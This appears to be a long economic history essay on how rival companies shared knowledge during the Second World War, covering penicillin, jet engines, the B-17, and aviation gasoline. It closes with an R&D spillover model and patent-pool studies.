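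By August 1943 chemists had found that penicillin contains sulfur. They then identified the pieces into which it breaks down, but still disagreed about how those pieces fitted together. The companies cooperated closely on this question, and in November 1944 Abbott, Lilly, Parke-Davis and Upjohn issued a joint report, *The Constitution of Penicillin G* (Science History Institute), on the structure of the form of the drug that American companies were making. Dorothy Hodgkin, an Oxford chemist, eventually settled the matter with X-rays. The molecule's core contains a strained ring of only four atoms that breaks open easily, so many of the reactions chemists would normally use to assemble such a molecule also destroy it.

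Merck came closest to a synthesis. On January 31, 1944, it reported that it had combined penicillamine, one of the breakdown products, with another compound and obtained a mixture that killed bacteria. Two months later a group at Oxford did the same with a slightly different starting material. Both groups had made penicillin, but only in traces. Vincent du Vigneaud's group at Cornell later separated enough of it from the mixture to prove it was penicillin, and published the result in 1946. Nobody raised the yield to a useful level.

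Roger Adams, a chemist on Clarke's committee, was already warning in April 1944 that a synthesis was not close. Fermentation was getting cheaper every month, so a synthetic process had to be better and better to be worth using. The government scaled down the synthesis program once fermentation had met its need for penicillin.

John Sheehan, who had worked on penicillin at Merck, finally synthesized a form of the drug at MIT in 1957, with money from Bristol Laboratories. His method was useful mainly for modifying the molecule and did not replace fermentation. In the same year, the British company Beecham found that it could extract the core of penicillin from ordinary fermentation broth and attach new side chains to it. This led to drugs such as ampicillin and amoxicillin, for which the mold still produced the core, the hardest part to make.

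Sharing does not seem to have caused the failure. The contractors were spending their own money and could still hope for patents, so they had the incentive that Solo found missing in the rubber program. They also had access to nearly everything known about penicillin on both sides of the Atlantic. But nobody yet had a gentle enough way to close a four-atom ring. Sheehan took more than a decade after the war to find one, starting from the wartime work, which the participants had published in 1949 in a book of more than a thousand pages.

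### Did the search for a synthesis delay penicillin?

Costello blames patents for delaying penicillin. He notes that four companies had the Peoria laboratory's patent application in December 1941, but the drug did not reach civilian hospitals until June 1944. He argues that the hope of patenting a synthesis drew the companies' researchers away from fermentation, which would have saved lives sooner.

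The timing fits the idea that work on synthesis delayed production by fermentation, and so does Merck's record. Merck put great effort into synthesis, started late on tank fermentation and ended up with a small share of the market. But it is hard to blame the synthesis program for the delay at other companies. Pfizer and Squibb both had synthesis contracts, and together they made well over half of the country's penicillin in 1944. Pfizer had also already bought the ice factory it turned into a penicillin plant when the contracts came at the end of 1943.

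Costello also assumes that the companies knew enough in 1941 to build large plants. They had a patent application, but not the cantaloupe strain that made deep tanks highly productive. An organic chemist who spent 1943 trying to work out the structure of penicillin might not have been much help in keeping a tank free of bacteria. The search for a synthesis probably did more harm by discouraging investment than by occupying chemists. A company that expected chemists to succeed within a year or two had good reason not to build a fermentation plant, whether or not anyone could patent the result.

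Costello also tries to measure what the companies learned from the program by counting their antibiotic patents from 1942 to 1956. Seven participants held an average of 47, while three companies outside the program held an average of about 53. He takes this as a sign that the synthesis research added little to useful knowledge. The evidence is weak because it covers only ten companies and the counts varied widely. Among the participants, Merck held 111 patents and Abbott held 10.

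Officials in 1943 could not know whether fermentation or synthesis would succeed. Backing both was sensible, as it had been to make butadiene from both alcohol and petroleum, and the companies were paying most of the cost. If there was a mistake, it was letting the prospect of synthesis slow the construction of fermentation tanks in 1942.

### A patent agreement with ranks

If a company had succeeded in synthesizing penicillin, it might have controlled the supply of the world's most important drug. The British ambassador in Washington warned London that a patent owner could "block some important step in production" or charge an extortionate price. One proposal was to put every penicillin patent into a national trust.

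Garrison, drawing on Bud's research, writes that the two governments instead negotiated a licensing agreement that ranked the participants. Both governments and one company, Merck, would receive free, non-exclusive licenses to all the relevant patents, for any purpose. Companies that the governments judged to have contributed less would get narrower rights. Some, for example, would have free use only of public bodies' patents, and only for limited purposes. *Technology transfer, intellectual property, and the fight for the soul of WHO* reports that the governments concluded the agreement after the war.

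The agreement applied the clause that let the OSRD divide patents among contributors. In principle, it addressed a problem that the rubber pool never solved, because a company that contributed more would own more of the results. But officials had to rank the contributions, which was difficult because hundreds of chemists had built on one another's reports, and a small finding in one laboratory might have saved another a year of wasted work. A company placed in the second rank would have objected.

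Nobody found out how well the ranking would work. Without a practical synthesis, the patents were worth very little, and no company had a reason to fight over its share.

### Openness or company skill?

In a 2013 article, Quinn credits the wartime program's success to government stewardship, cooperation within the industry and the open exchange of scientific information. He thinks governments that want new antibiotics today should learn from this and rely less on financial rewards for companies. Garrison, who used Quinn's article as a main source, drew a similar lesson for COVID-19 vaccines in 2021 and argued that governments should compel companies to share patents and know-how if encouragement failed.

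Oxford did not patent penicillin, the Peoria laboratory found the broth and the strain, and the government gave both away. Companies in countries that were cut off from this work did badly. The University of Oxford case study lists France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, the Soviet Union and China as countries that tried to manufacture penicillin during the war from published research and failed. Good instruction evidently saved a great deal of time. In 1947 Merck sent scientists to teach Japanese companies. Ten companies were making the drug when the scientists left seven months later, and within three years Japan made all the penicillin it needed.

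*The Discovery of Penicillin* (Gaynes, 2017) describes how researchers in the occupied Netherlands developed their own production methods and brought penicillin to market in 1946. A capable group could therefore produce the drug on its own, though not in time for the war.

Other accounts put more emphasis on money and markets. Costello estimates that Oxford spent about $75,000 turning Fleming's discovery into a workable drug. Building the American plants cost nearly $30 million. Swann cites Federal Trade Commission figures showing that thirteen companies paid for their own plants, four relied entirely on government money and two combined private and public money. The government also let companies write off part of the cost quickly for tax purposes. Sampat notes that subsidies, technical help and a guaranteed buyer made the work profitable even without patents on the drug.

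The companies could afford this risk because penicillin plants were cheap by wartime standards. The rubber plants cost more than twenty times as much. Rubber makers also feared the return of natural rubber, while penicillin producers had only a chemical synthesis to fear. They could also expect to sell the drug to civilians who had never been able to buy it.

Quinn's case is stronger for the public research than for the exchange between companies. If rivals had learned nothing from Pfizer, the country would still have had Pfizer's output, nearly half the 1944 supply, plus whatever the rivals could make with their older methods. Without the Peoria laboratory's work, however, Pfizer would have had to find its own broth and strain. Exchange between companies may have mattered more in 1945, when output was several times higher and more producers were using tanks.

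The British experience is further evidence that sharing information was not enough. British companies had the original discovery, regular reports from America and skilled chemists, but they had no modern plants, and the information was of little use until somebody spent a lot of money to apply it. American companies spent that money quickly because the government had promised to buy the drug, helped them get equipment and given them a process that worked. These things reinforced one another, so it would be rash to base a policy on only one of them.

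### Cheap penicillin and the turn to patents

The sharing ended soon after the war, and by 1946 American companies had become unwilling to discuss their latest methods. When the United Nations relief agency set out to build penicillin plants in six European countries, the United States provided most of the money, but Canada supplied most of the equipment and training. Merck offered to help India build a plant in return for fifteen years of royalties and further payments after that. India instead accepted help from the World Health Organization and UNICEF, and opened a publicly owned plant in 1955.

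Many people in Britain felt cheated. Oxford's researchers had shared penicillin without asking for anything in return, so they had no claim on the improvements that others made to it. British manufacturers were now paying American companies for the know-how to produce the drug. In 1949 the government created a public corporation to patent and license British inventions, and the corporation patented the cephalosporins, the next important family of antibiotics to come out of Oxford.

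In the United States, the lack of patents let any company make penicillin, and many companies bought it in bulk and sold it under their own names. Prices fell sharply between 1945 and 1950. By 1950, Lederle and four other producers had left the business and two new ones had entered. Pfizer's president, John McKeen, said that making penicillin and streptomycin was a way to "lose your shirt in a hurry". By the late 1950s both drugs were cheap enough for farmers to put in animal feed, according to Time's *Government Dissent on Wonder Drugs*.

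Streptomycin, the first effective drug against tuberculosis, was patented, but no single company kept a monopoly on it. Albert Schatz, a student in Selman Waksman's laboratory at Rutgers University, discovered it in 1943. Merck had paid for some of Waksman's research in return for the rights to his patents, but Waksman persuaded the company to give up exclusive control. Merck received a $500,000 credit against its future royalties, and Rutgers licensed eight companies, including Merck. The price soon fell, as penicillin's had.

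Companies therefore looked for drugs that they could patent and keep to themselves. Waksman had shown them how to find such drugs by testing thousands of soil samples for microbes that kill bacteria. Lederle began selling chlortetracycline in December 1948, and Parke-Davis followed with chloramphenicol in March 1949. Pfizer tested about 100,000 soil samples before it found oxytetracycline. These broad-spectrum antibiotics worked against many more kinds of bacteria than penicillin, and each company refused to license its drug to the others. Pfizer, which had always sold its products to other drug companies, hired salesmen and marketed directly to doctors. By 1956 broad-spectrum drugs made up 55 percent of the antibiotic market.

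A defender of patents could argue that open competition had made penicillin unprofitable, and that companies paid for the next generation of drugs only because they could own them. Costello thinks competition deserves more credit. He notes that Lederle and Parke-Davis, with their outdated surface plants, had both done badly in penicillin and looked for new drugs because they could not make money on the old one. Pfizer fits this pattern less well, since it had been the most successful penicillin producer, though it too was losing its profits to cheap competition.

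The two explanations are compatible. Low prices gave companies a reason to move away from penicillin, and patents made other antibiotics an attractive alternative. However, Costello found that companies discovered fewer important antibiotics after securing their monopolies. The Federal Trade Commission accused six companies of rigging the price of tetracycline, which is closely related to the Lederle and Pfizer drugs. The companies denied it. Five of the six had made penicillin for the government during the war.

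## Jet engines, aircraft and aviation fuel: other ways of sharing between rivals

The rubber and penicillin companies shared mainly by licensing patents and circulating research reports. Companies working on military aviation also shared in other ways. British firms developing jet engines met to discuss common problems, but each kept designing its own engine. American aircraft makers built a bomber designed by a competitor. Oil companies shipped one another ingredients for aviation gasoline, so a refinery could use a competitor's product without learning how to make it.

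### Britain's jet engine committee

Royal Air Force officer Frank Whittle's company, Power Jets, was formally founded on January 27, 1936, to develop and manufacture the jet engines he designed, according to the Science Museum Group. In a jet engine, a compressor forces air into a chamber where fuel burns. The hot gas spins a turbine, which drives the compressor, and then rushes out of the back, pushing the aircraft forward.

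Whittle learned early that showing his work to others could help them more than him. The timeline *Power Jets a brief resumé* records that an Air Ministry official asked him for a description of the engine so that the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's aviation laboratory, could give an opinion. Whittle had received its negative opinion by March 1937. But an official committee considered the opinion and concluded that the ministry should take up gas turbine research urgently. The ministry gave the work to its own laboratory, with the electrical company Metropolitan-Vickers as subcontractor, and gave Power Jets no money.

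British Thomson-Houston, which built Whittle's first engine, and Metropolitan-Vickers both belonged to Associated Electrical Industries. Common ownership did not make them cooperate, and they stayed commercial rivals long after the war. The group dropped both names in 1960.

The government began paying for some of the work at Whittle's company, Power Jets, in 1938. His engine first flew in May 1941, in the experimental E28/39 aircraft, and several aircraft engine makers then wanted to use the technology. Harold Roxbee Cox, who was responsible for jet development at the Ministry of Aircraft Production, recalls in Cranfield University's *Gas Turbine Collaboration Committee* that they all had ideas but "hesitated to share them with Whittle or each other". He set up the committee of that name in 1941 to speed up the work, and it first met that October at a Birmingham hotel.

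Roxbee Cox told the companies to patent their ideas before discussing them. If Rolls-Royce engineers described a better combustion chamber at a meeting before applying for a patent, for example, Bristol might patent it. Once Rolls-Royce had applied, it could explain the idea to everyone and still own it. In the GR-S pool, by contrast, companies had to license their patents to one another free of charge.

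This rule worked best for ideas that an engineer could describe in a patent application. A company could still keep an idea secret until its application was ready, and it could keep its know-how secret indefinitely, such as how to make a turbine blade that did not crack. But the members met at one another's premises, where a visiting engineer could see things that nobody had put in a report.

Roxbee Cox lists seven members: Power Jets, Metropolitan-Vickers, de Havilland, Ricardo, Bristol, Armstrong Siddeley and Rolls-Royce. His list may be incomplete, because Cranfield University's *World War II* says that all the companies then working on jet engines took part, and he omits Rover, which was making engines to Whittle's design in 1941.

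The committee circulated progress reports and set up panels on particular problems, according to The National Archives' *Ministry of Aircraft Production and successors*. One panel studied turbine disks, the spinning wheels that hold the blades. *Turbine Disks for Jet Propulsion Units* (Johnson, 1956) explains that experience with steam turbines was little help in designing them. Disks were a good subject for rivals to study together because every company needed disks that did not fail, and the companies could still compete on the rest of the engine.

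The panel worked until 1949, so Roxbee Cox was probably slightly wrong in recalling that the committee lasted three years after the war. The members may have been willing to continue in peacetime because they kept their patents and the government was still an important customer.

The Gloster Meteor, Britain's first operational jet fighter, reached a squadron in July 1944, a little over three years after the E28/39 flew. Its Rolls-Royce engines descended from Whittle's design. Roxbee Cox called the committee a notable success, but he had created it himself. It is hard to say how much time the committee saved, since Rolls-Royce had been helping Whittle before it existed.

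### How Power Jets lost its lead

Roxbee Cox thought that Rolls-Royce gained the most from the committee. Like Pfizer in penicillin, it had the engineers and factories to turn shared knowledge into a product. It also gave help in return. According to Grace's Guide, Stanley Hooker, who led the company's work on superchargers (compressors for piston engines), met Whittle in 1940. Rolls-Royce agreed to make key parts for Whittle, and its engineers helped to cure surging, a breakdown of the airflow through the compressor.

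Power Jets had no comparable factories, and the government did not intend it to get them. During the war the government was the only customer for jet engines, so it could decide what each company did. It confined Power Jets to research and development and left production to companies such as Rolls-Royce and de Havilland, according to a 1946 newspaper report, *Whittle's Team Leave Jet Engine Industry* (Papers Past). Power Jets was to be a general consultant to the industry, earning its income from commissions. This was a weak position because its clients would need a consultant less as they learned more.

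The government took over Power Jets in March 1944. The next month, Stafford Cripps, the Minister of Aircraft Production, told Parliament that he wanted a research center whose results would go to the private companies (Hansard, 1944). The government was already paying these companies under contract to develop engines, in facilities it had largely supplied, and would now give them Power Jets' findings too.

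A new state-owned company, Power Jets (Research and Development), carried on the work. In 1946 the state turned it into a government department, the National Gas Turbine Establishment. The minister, John Wilmot, explained in Hansard (1946) that established manufacturers had large resources and could expand quickly in another war. An official statement reported in Papers Past's *Research in Future* said the change was not a criticism of how the company had conducted its business, but Whittle's team left.

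Sharing probably did Power Jets less harm than the decision to keep it out of production. Wilmot's reasoning was sensible for a country at war, and a small research company might have struggled to mass-produce engines. But because Power Jets could not manufacture engines, it could not earn money from the improvements that Rolls-Royce and the others reported to the committee, even though it had started the field and they could earn money from its work.

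### One bomber from three companies

The four-engine Boeing B-17 Flying Fortress bomber already worked, and the United States wanted more than Boeing could build. According to a news report from the end of June 1941, reprinted in Papers Past's *Pooling Scheme*, Boeing, Douglas and Lockheed's subsidiary Vega would all make it. Each company would assemble complete aircraft at its own Pacific coast plant, and the parts would be interchangeable.

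Boeing had to share enough information to make parts from different factories interchangeable. For a mechanic to fit a Vega-built wing panel to a Boeing-built aircraft, both factories had to use the same dimensions and put every bolt hole in the same place. Vega and Douglas needed Boeing's drawings and specifications, and they also needed to see how Boeing used them. A wartime photograph at the Detroit Public Library shows engineers and production experts from Douglas studying a B-17 at Boeing's Seattle plant before their own factory in Long Beach opened. Douglas engineers did not have to know in advance what to ask for, whereas a rubber company applying to the technical adviser did.

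Boeing, in turn, was building Douglas's Boston attack bomber in Seattle for Britain. The arrangements covered particular aircraft that were already in production, so neither company had to show the other what it planned to build next, and they could compete for the next contract as before.

The industry also had fewer patent issues to settle because it had formed a patent pool, the Manufacturers Aircraft Association, under government pressure in 1917. The association still had an entry in the Aerospace Industries Association's *The 1943 Aircraft Year Book* (1943).

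The West Coast companies later exchanged know-how more widely. Time reported that around the spring of 1942, manufacturers including Donald Douglas and Lockheed's Robert Gross decided to pool what their companies knew. This led to the Aircraft War Production Council, which the companies ran themselves. In April 1943, executives from Curtiss-Wright, Martin, Bell and other Eastern companies traveled to California to join the West Coast companies in a national council meant to cut red tape in aircraft production.

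The national council also dealt with matters that had little to do with know-how. Folder titles in the Truman Library's *Records National Aircraft War Production Council* include civilian production and the disposal of surplus planes. Rivals who met to solve production problems could evidently use the same organization to discuss their common interests after the war, and antitrust lawyers tend to worry about such discussions.

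### What Boeing got for it

The companies earned their money by selling aircraft to the government, which could later renegotiate a contract to recover profits it thought excessive. In *Renegotiation of the Aircraft Industry*, the Aerospace Industries Association complained that Boeing had developed the B-17 with its own capital but kept a very small share of its 1942 sales as profit after taxes and renegotiation, while the government had allowed General Motors 8.3 percent.

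This comparison is weaker than it looks. It is unclear from the complaint whether the General Motors figure was also after taxes, and a company working in government-financed plants can earn a good return on its own money from a small margin on very large sales. The industry still had a point about incentives, because a margin on sales rewards a company for the aircraft it builds but not for those its competitors build to its design.

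Douglas and Vega built 5,750 of the 12,731 B-17s, or 45 percent. Boeing would have built some of these if the government had given it the extra factories instead, so the country gained fewer than 5,750 bombers from the pool.

Labor hours are harder to connect with the pool. A table in the official history of the Army Air Forces, hosted by ibiblio, shows that the work needed to build one B-17 at Seattle fell 47 percent, from 35,400 hours in January 1943 to 18,600 a year later. But factories usually get faster as they build more of the same thing, and the same table shows drops of 56 percent for Douglas's C-54 transport, which no other company made, and 59 percent for Republic's P-47 fighter. The B-17's drop was the median of the seven aircraft listed. Douglas and Vega could have saved time by learning from Boeing, but figures from Boeing's own Seattle factory wouldn't show that.

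### Aviation gasoline: one national refinery

Octane measures how much an engine can compress a fuel before it burns too early and causes knocking. Fighters and bombers needed 100-octane gasoline because their engines got more power from higher compression. Refiners made it by blending ordinary gasoline with higher-octane components, such as alkylate, and adding a little lead. Few refineries could make every component, but many could make at least one.

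The Petroleum Administration for War, led by Interior Secretary Harold Ickes, organized the program. Roosevelt had created the agency's predecessor in May 1941. In a 1943 handbook, the agency said that the country had to treat the separate companies' plants as parts of "one vast national refinery". The handbook and many other records appear in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2025) for a dispute between Louisiana parishes and oil companies.

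The agency relied on committees of oil executives and technical staff from many companies. The committees worked out how much each refinery could process, which crude oils suited it and how much it had in storage. They kept "scoreboards" of stocks and output at each plant, and used them to send crude to the refineries that could make the most war products from it, even if another company owned the crude. In peacetime, a competitor could have used this information to work out a refiner's costs and plan against it.

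From July 1942, a planned blending program also moved finished and half-finished components between refineries. Shell already did this within its own business, making alkylate and another component, cumene, at its plant in Norco, Louisiana, and shipping them to Houston for blending. The agency wanted companies to do the same with one another.

Moving fuel components between companies reduced the need to share know-how. If one company was good at making alkylate and another had spare blending capacity, the second could blend the first's alkylate. The companies had to disclose what they could make and how much, but not necessarily how they made it. Shell's contract of October 1942 did not require it to teach its methods to anyone. Refiners may well have exchanged more through the committees or private patent agreements, but moving the components was useful even if they did not.

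The agency also looked abroad for know-how that American refiners lacked. According to Miller's *The Story of the Technical Oil Mission* (1945), a mission to conquered Germany began with officials who had hoped early on to find technical information there that American industry could use.

### How refiners earned their money

Defense Supplies Corporation, a government company, bought the gasoline. The Army and Navy could buy only a year ahead, but the corporation's contracts could run for up to three years, which gave refiners more confidence to expand. Shell's contract set a base price of 13.5 cents a gallon.

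The contract protected Shell from losing money when it used a competitor's components. Suppose Shell could make a gallon of alkylate for 12 cents but, at the government's request, bought one from another refiner for 14 cents and paid a cent to transport it. The government would add 3 cents to cover the difference. Under the blending program, the government also repaid companies for other costs that made no commercial sense.

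Shell also had a stronger incentive to improve its process than the rubber plant operators did. Its contract price moved with the cost of crude oil and with general wholesale prices, and Shell could ask for more if the war raised its costs. But the price did not fall when Shell became more efficient. At 9,000 barrels a day, saving one cent a gallon would have earned Shell almost $1.4 million a year before taxes. A rubber operator that made a similar saving would have passed all of it to the government.

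Shell stated in the contract that its price included nothing for royalties on any process it used, so it had to pay any royalties it owed out of the 13.5 cents. If a competitor's process saved one cent a gallon and cost a quarter of a cent in royalties, Shell would still gain three-quarters of a cent by adopting it. This avoided the rubber program's penalty for using a rival's invention.

These incentives may not have applied to every refinery. Shell had paid for its own expansion, but the government spent over $235 million on aviation gasoline facilities at 29 refineries, and the contracts for those facilities may have had different terms.

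### How much did the oil companies choose?

Refiners had little choice about taking part. An agency official wrote in 1943 that they were not in fact free to decide whether to sign a contract. The agency could cut a company's crude supply, restrict its transportation or deny it priority for materials. Ickes had warned the industry in August 1941 that if he could not get results by cooperation, he would get them some other way.

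Experts in the Louisiana dispute disagree about the government's role in this cooperation. A. J. Gravel, whose evidence supports the oil companies, emphasizes federal control. Jay Brigham, a historian on the other side, emphasizes that the industry supplied the information and did the work. Both were writing for a party with an interest in the answer, since the companies wanted the cases in federal court on the grounds that they had acted under federal direction. But their accounts are compatible, because the government decided that refiners would cooperate and the refiners worked out most of the details.

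American refineries raised their output of 100-octane gasoline from 40,000 barrels a day to 514,000 during the war. The oil they processed rose by only about 30 percent, so most of the increase came from turning more of each barrel into 100-octane, about 10 percent instead of about 1 percent. New plants and a guaranteed buyer must have been responsible for much of this change. Shell, for example, had more than tripled its capacity, from 2,900 barrels a day, before its contract took effect. The program might have grown faster still if it had not competed with rubber for equipment. According to Time, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson blamed rubber's priority for shortages that grounded training planes.

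The industry wanted the same arrangement again. The National Petroleum Council (1949), which advised the Interior Department, recommended another partnership with a specialized agency of experienced oil people and quick antitrust clearance. It warned that trying to "take over" the industry would probably be inefficient. Oil executives naturally preferred to keep running their own companies, but their case for expert staff is convincing if you compare the petroleum agency with the thinly staffed Rubber Reserve.

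Expert staff bring conflicts of interest. The council wanted recruits from industry to keep their investments and pension rights, but would not let them deal with their former employers on the government's behalf. An official could follow that rule and still favor policies that suited the large oil companies as a group.

| | Jet engines | B-17 and the aircraft council | 100-octane gasoline |
|---|---|---|---|
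| **Organizer** | Roxbee Cox at Britain's Ministry of Aircraft Production | Boeing, Douglas and Vega built the B-17 for the government; the companies ran the council | Petroleum Administration for War, through industry committees |
| **Shared** | Progress reports, patented ideas and work on common problems | A finished design and the methods for building it | Crude oil, fuel components and data on each refinery |
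| **Kept private** | Ideas not yet patented, and any know-how a company chose not to disclose | Designs for future aircraft | Process know-how, at least under Shell's contract |
| **Payment** | Government development contracts; the state bought Power Jets | Sales of aircraft, less profits recovered by renegotiation | A price per gallon, plus the extra cost of using other refiners' components |
| **Result** | Jet fighter in service about three years after the first test flight | Douglas and Vega built 45 percent of all B-17s | Output rose from 40,000 to 514,000 barrels a day |

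## What economic theory and statistical studies say about sharing and invention

When companies share research, each discovery reaches more factories. But the company that paid for the discovery gains less from it because its rivals' costs fall too, so it may spend less on later research. Solo thought this loss of incentive had ruined the government's rubber research, while the War Production Board expected shared methods to multiply penicillin output. Economists have modeled the conflict between these two effects and looked for evidence of it in patents and publications.

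### A model of two rivals

The standard model comes from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Two companies make the same product. Each decides how much research to do and then how much to produce. The model uses these symbols:

- **q** is one company's output, and **Q** is the output of both together.
- **a − bQ** is the price at which customers will buy Q units. Nobody buys at price a, and b measures how fast the price falls as output rises.
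- **A** is the cost of making one unit before any research. The difference a − A is the market margin.
- **x** is a company's own research, measured by how much it lowers that company's unit cost, and **y** is its rival's research.
- **β** (beta) is the spillover, the share of each cost reduction that the other company gets free. It is 0 if companies learn nothing from each other and 1 if they learn everything.
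- **γ** (gamma) sets the price of research. Research of x costs γx²/2, so each further reduction costs more than the last.

A company's unit cost after research is A − x − βy, and its profit is:

profit = (a − bQ)q − (A − x − βy)q − γx²/2

To solve the model, start with the second decision. Once both companies have done their research, each picks the output that earns it the most, given what the other produces:

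q = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x + (2β − 1)y] / 3b

The term (2β − 1)y is the effect of the rival's research. If the rival does one more unit of research, its own unit cost falls by 1 and this company's falls by β. This company wants to produce more because its own cost is lower, but less because its rival's cost is lower too. The two effects cancel when β is one half, so the rival's research helps this company when β is higher and hurts it when β is lower.

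Now go back to the first decision. If each company sets its own research budget to maximize its own profit, it chooses:

x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

If the companies set their research budgets together to maximize their combined profit, but still compete for customers, each does:

x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

The joint budget leads to more research when β is greater than one half and less when it is smaller. Companies that plan together consider how their research affects each other, so they agree to do more when it mostly helps and less when it mostly harms.

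### What the model gives in numbers

Suppose the market margin is 10, b is 1 and γ is 2. The table shows what the companies do under five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Spillover | Research per company | Fall in unit cost | Total output | Profit per company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets, little sharing | 0.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 8.8 | 12.3 |
| Joint budget, little sharing | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 7.9 | 13.2 |
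| Separate budgets, full sharing | 1 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 8.6 | 16.3 |
| Joint budget, full sharing | 1 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 20.0 |
| Joint budget and joint sales | 1 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 25.0 |

When companies share little and set their research budgets separately, each does 2.6 units of research. Its unit cost falls by 3.2, because it also gets a fifth of what its rival discovers. If a government then makes the companies share everything but leaves each to pay for its own research, each cuts its research to 1.4 units. If they also set their budgets together, each raises its research to 4 units, and its unit cost falls by 8.

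Customers do worst when companies set a joint research budget but share little with each other. The companies use the joint budget to slow their research, and they earn more by doing so.

In the last row, the companies also stop competing for customers. They do even more research, because they keep more of the benefit, but they sell 10 units instead of 12, at a higher price. Their profits are highest in this case, which gives companies that cooperate on research a reason to cooperate on sales too. Hamilton and his colleagues in the Antitrust Division worried that they would.

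Pooling can reduce research without making the outcome worse. At a spillover of zero, two separate companies would each do 2.9 units of research and cut their costs by 2.9. With full sharing, each does half as much research and gets the other half from its rival, so both end up with the same costs as before. Each spends only a quarter as much, because research becomes more expensive the more a company does. Customers would pay the same price, but the pool would look like a failure if judged by its research spending or number of discoveries.

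### How well the model fits the wartime pools

The model's creators called their analysis "very partial". In the model, research always succeeds and the two companies' results always add up. Real companies may duplicate each other's work, in which case sharing saves more than the model implies. They may also try different approaches when nobody knows which will succeed, and a joint plan could drop the one that would have worked.

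The model also assumes that a company earns more when its costs fall, but a rubber plant's operator earned the same fixed fee whatever its costs. Under that contract, the model predicts that the operator does no research at any level of spillover. Penicillin makers fit the model better because they sold their own product and could keep much of what they saved.

The government's rubber research budget somewhat resembles the joint budget in the table, since one body set the total and every GR-S operator could use the results. But in the model, companies choose a large budget because they expect to profit from it, whereas officials set the rubber budget and the companies doing the research had little to gain if it succeeded.

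A government also cannot set the spillover simply by writing it into a contract. In a correction to their paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) explain that it depends on the kind of research and product as well as on the companies' agreement. General research spreads more easily than work on a particular application, and results spread more easily when the product is standardized. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin describe a spillover of 1 as perfect communication, such as companies might get from integrated laboratories.

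Few of the wartime arrangements came close to full sharing. Penicillin makers that received a culture of the best mold got nearly its full benefit, but a butadiene producer that had to ask the technical adviser for reports it had never heard of probably got much less than half of what its rivals knew. If so, the model suggests that letting these companies plan their research together could have reduced the amount they did.

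Companies can pool some of their research and keep the rest private. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models companies that run shared and private projects side by side. What they learn from the shared projects makes their private research more productive, so each kind of research encourages the other. In the model, when two companies compete, the shared part is between 20 and 80 percent of the total. General Tire did something similar when its private work on oil extension built on the cold rubber that the government program was introducing.

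### Seized German patents after the First World War

The American seizure of German chemical patents during the First World War lets economists test what happens when a government opens some companies' inventions to their competitors. The Chemical Foundation licensed 727 of the patents to 326 American companies between 1919 and 1926.

Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, sorted nearly 130,000 American patents from 1875 to 1939 into the patent office's narrow technical categories. Of the 7,248 categories, 336 contained at least one of the licensed German patents. They compared how much patenting by American inventors changed after the licensing in those 336 categories with how much it changed in the others. This removes the effect of anything that helped all of organic chemistry equally, such as better scientific training.

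American inventors patented 20 to 25 percent more in the licensed categories than the comparison would predict. The increase became clear in 1927 and was largest in the 1930s. Allowing for the two or three years the patent office usually took to grant a patent, inventors did most of the extra work six to nine years after most of the licenses were issued.

A lack of know-how probably explains much of the delay. Du Pont's first batches of indigo dye came out green. The German company BASF had patented its process for making ammonia without revealing the catalyst, and American companies needed almost a decade to reproduce the process. Winthrop, which would later work on synthetic penicillin, had acquired Bayer's machines as well as its patents, but it could not make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell because the authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors.

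Moser and Voena also studied Du Pont separately and found that its own licenses had about four times as much effect on its patenting as other companies' licenses did. This suggests that Du Pont learned more by making the products than by reading the public patents.

The companies chose which patents to license, so they might have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and Voena checked for this in several ways. Patenting had followed similar trends in the two groups of categories before the war. French inventors, who could not get licenses, showed no similar increase afterward. The results also held when the analysis used all the German patents that companies could have licensed, instead of only those they did. Together, these checks are strong evidence that the licenses caused much of the increase.

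The seizure does not seem to have discouraged the Germans either. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that the American licensing was associated with a 28 percent rise in invention in Germany. New American competitors may have pushed German companies to stay ahead, though other explanations are possible.

This evidence supports the idea that access to a rival's patents can lead to more invention. But it is only weak evidence about the drawbacks of sharing, because the American licensees did not have to share their own discoveries with competitors. A company in the GR-S pool received its rivals' patents and had to share its own. The GR-S companies also had the patents for less than four years before the war ended, so even a successful pool might have produced few inventions by 1945.

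### Patent pools in the 1930s

Private patent pools are closer to the wartime agreements in one respect, because their members both contributed patents and received rights to use those of other members. During the Depression the federal government tolerated such pools, hoping they would help the economy recover, and it exempted most industries from antitrust law between 1933 and 1935. Serious antitrust enforcement resumed in 1938 under Thurman Arnold.

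In *Patent Pools, Competition, and Innovation* (2013), Lampe and Moser studied 20 pools that formed between 1930 and 1938, in products from Phillips screws to aircraft instruments. They used 75,396 patent applications from 1921 to 1948 and a method similar to Moser and Voena's, comparing 433 technical categories that contained pool patents with 828 closely related categories that did not.

Lampe and Moser found that patent applications in a category fell by 14 percent for each additional patent that a pool included there. The decline was 56 percent where the pool combined patents from competing companies, but there was no statistically significant change where all the patents had come from one member. The 56 percent figure is based on only 38 categories, so its exact size is uncertain, but the contrast suggests that lost competition caused the decline.

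Companies outside the pools had filed about 97 percent of the patents, so most of the decline cannot have come from pool members who stopped inventing because they could use one another's work. When Lampe and Moser removed the members' patents from the data, the result hardly changed.

Outsiders had good reason to stay away. A pool of two large makers of furniture slipcovers filed its first lawsuit nine days after it formed and had sued four competitors by 1941. Some pools also divided up markets. Bendix, an American maker of aircraft instruments, agreed not to sell carburetors in Europe, and four European companies agreed in return not to sell them in the United States or Canada.

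Companies may also have patented less only because they felt less need to protect themselves from lawsuits by patenting minor ideas. Lampe and Moser therefore gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited often. With this weighting, the decline was 11 percent instead of 14 percent, which suggests that minor patents account for only a small part of it.

They also looked at color film, where they could follow an invention directly. In the early 1930s Technicolor filmed in color by running three strips of film through a special camera. Technicolor and Eastman Kodak were separately trying to develop a single strip that would work in ordinary cameras. The two companies pooled their patents in 1934, and the research slowed. Until 1945 their agreement kept Kodak from commercially processing wide film of this type.

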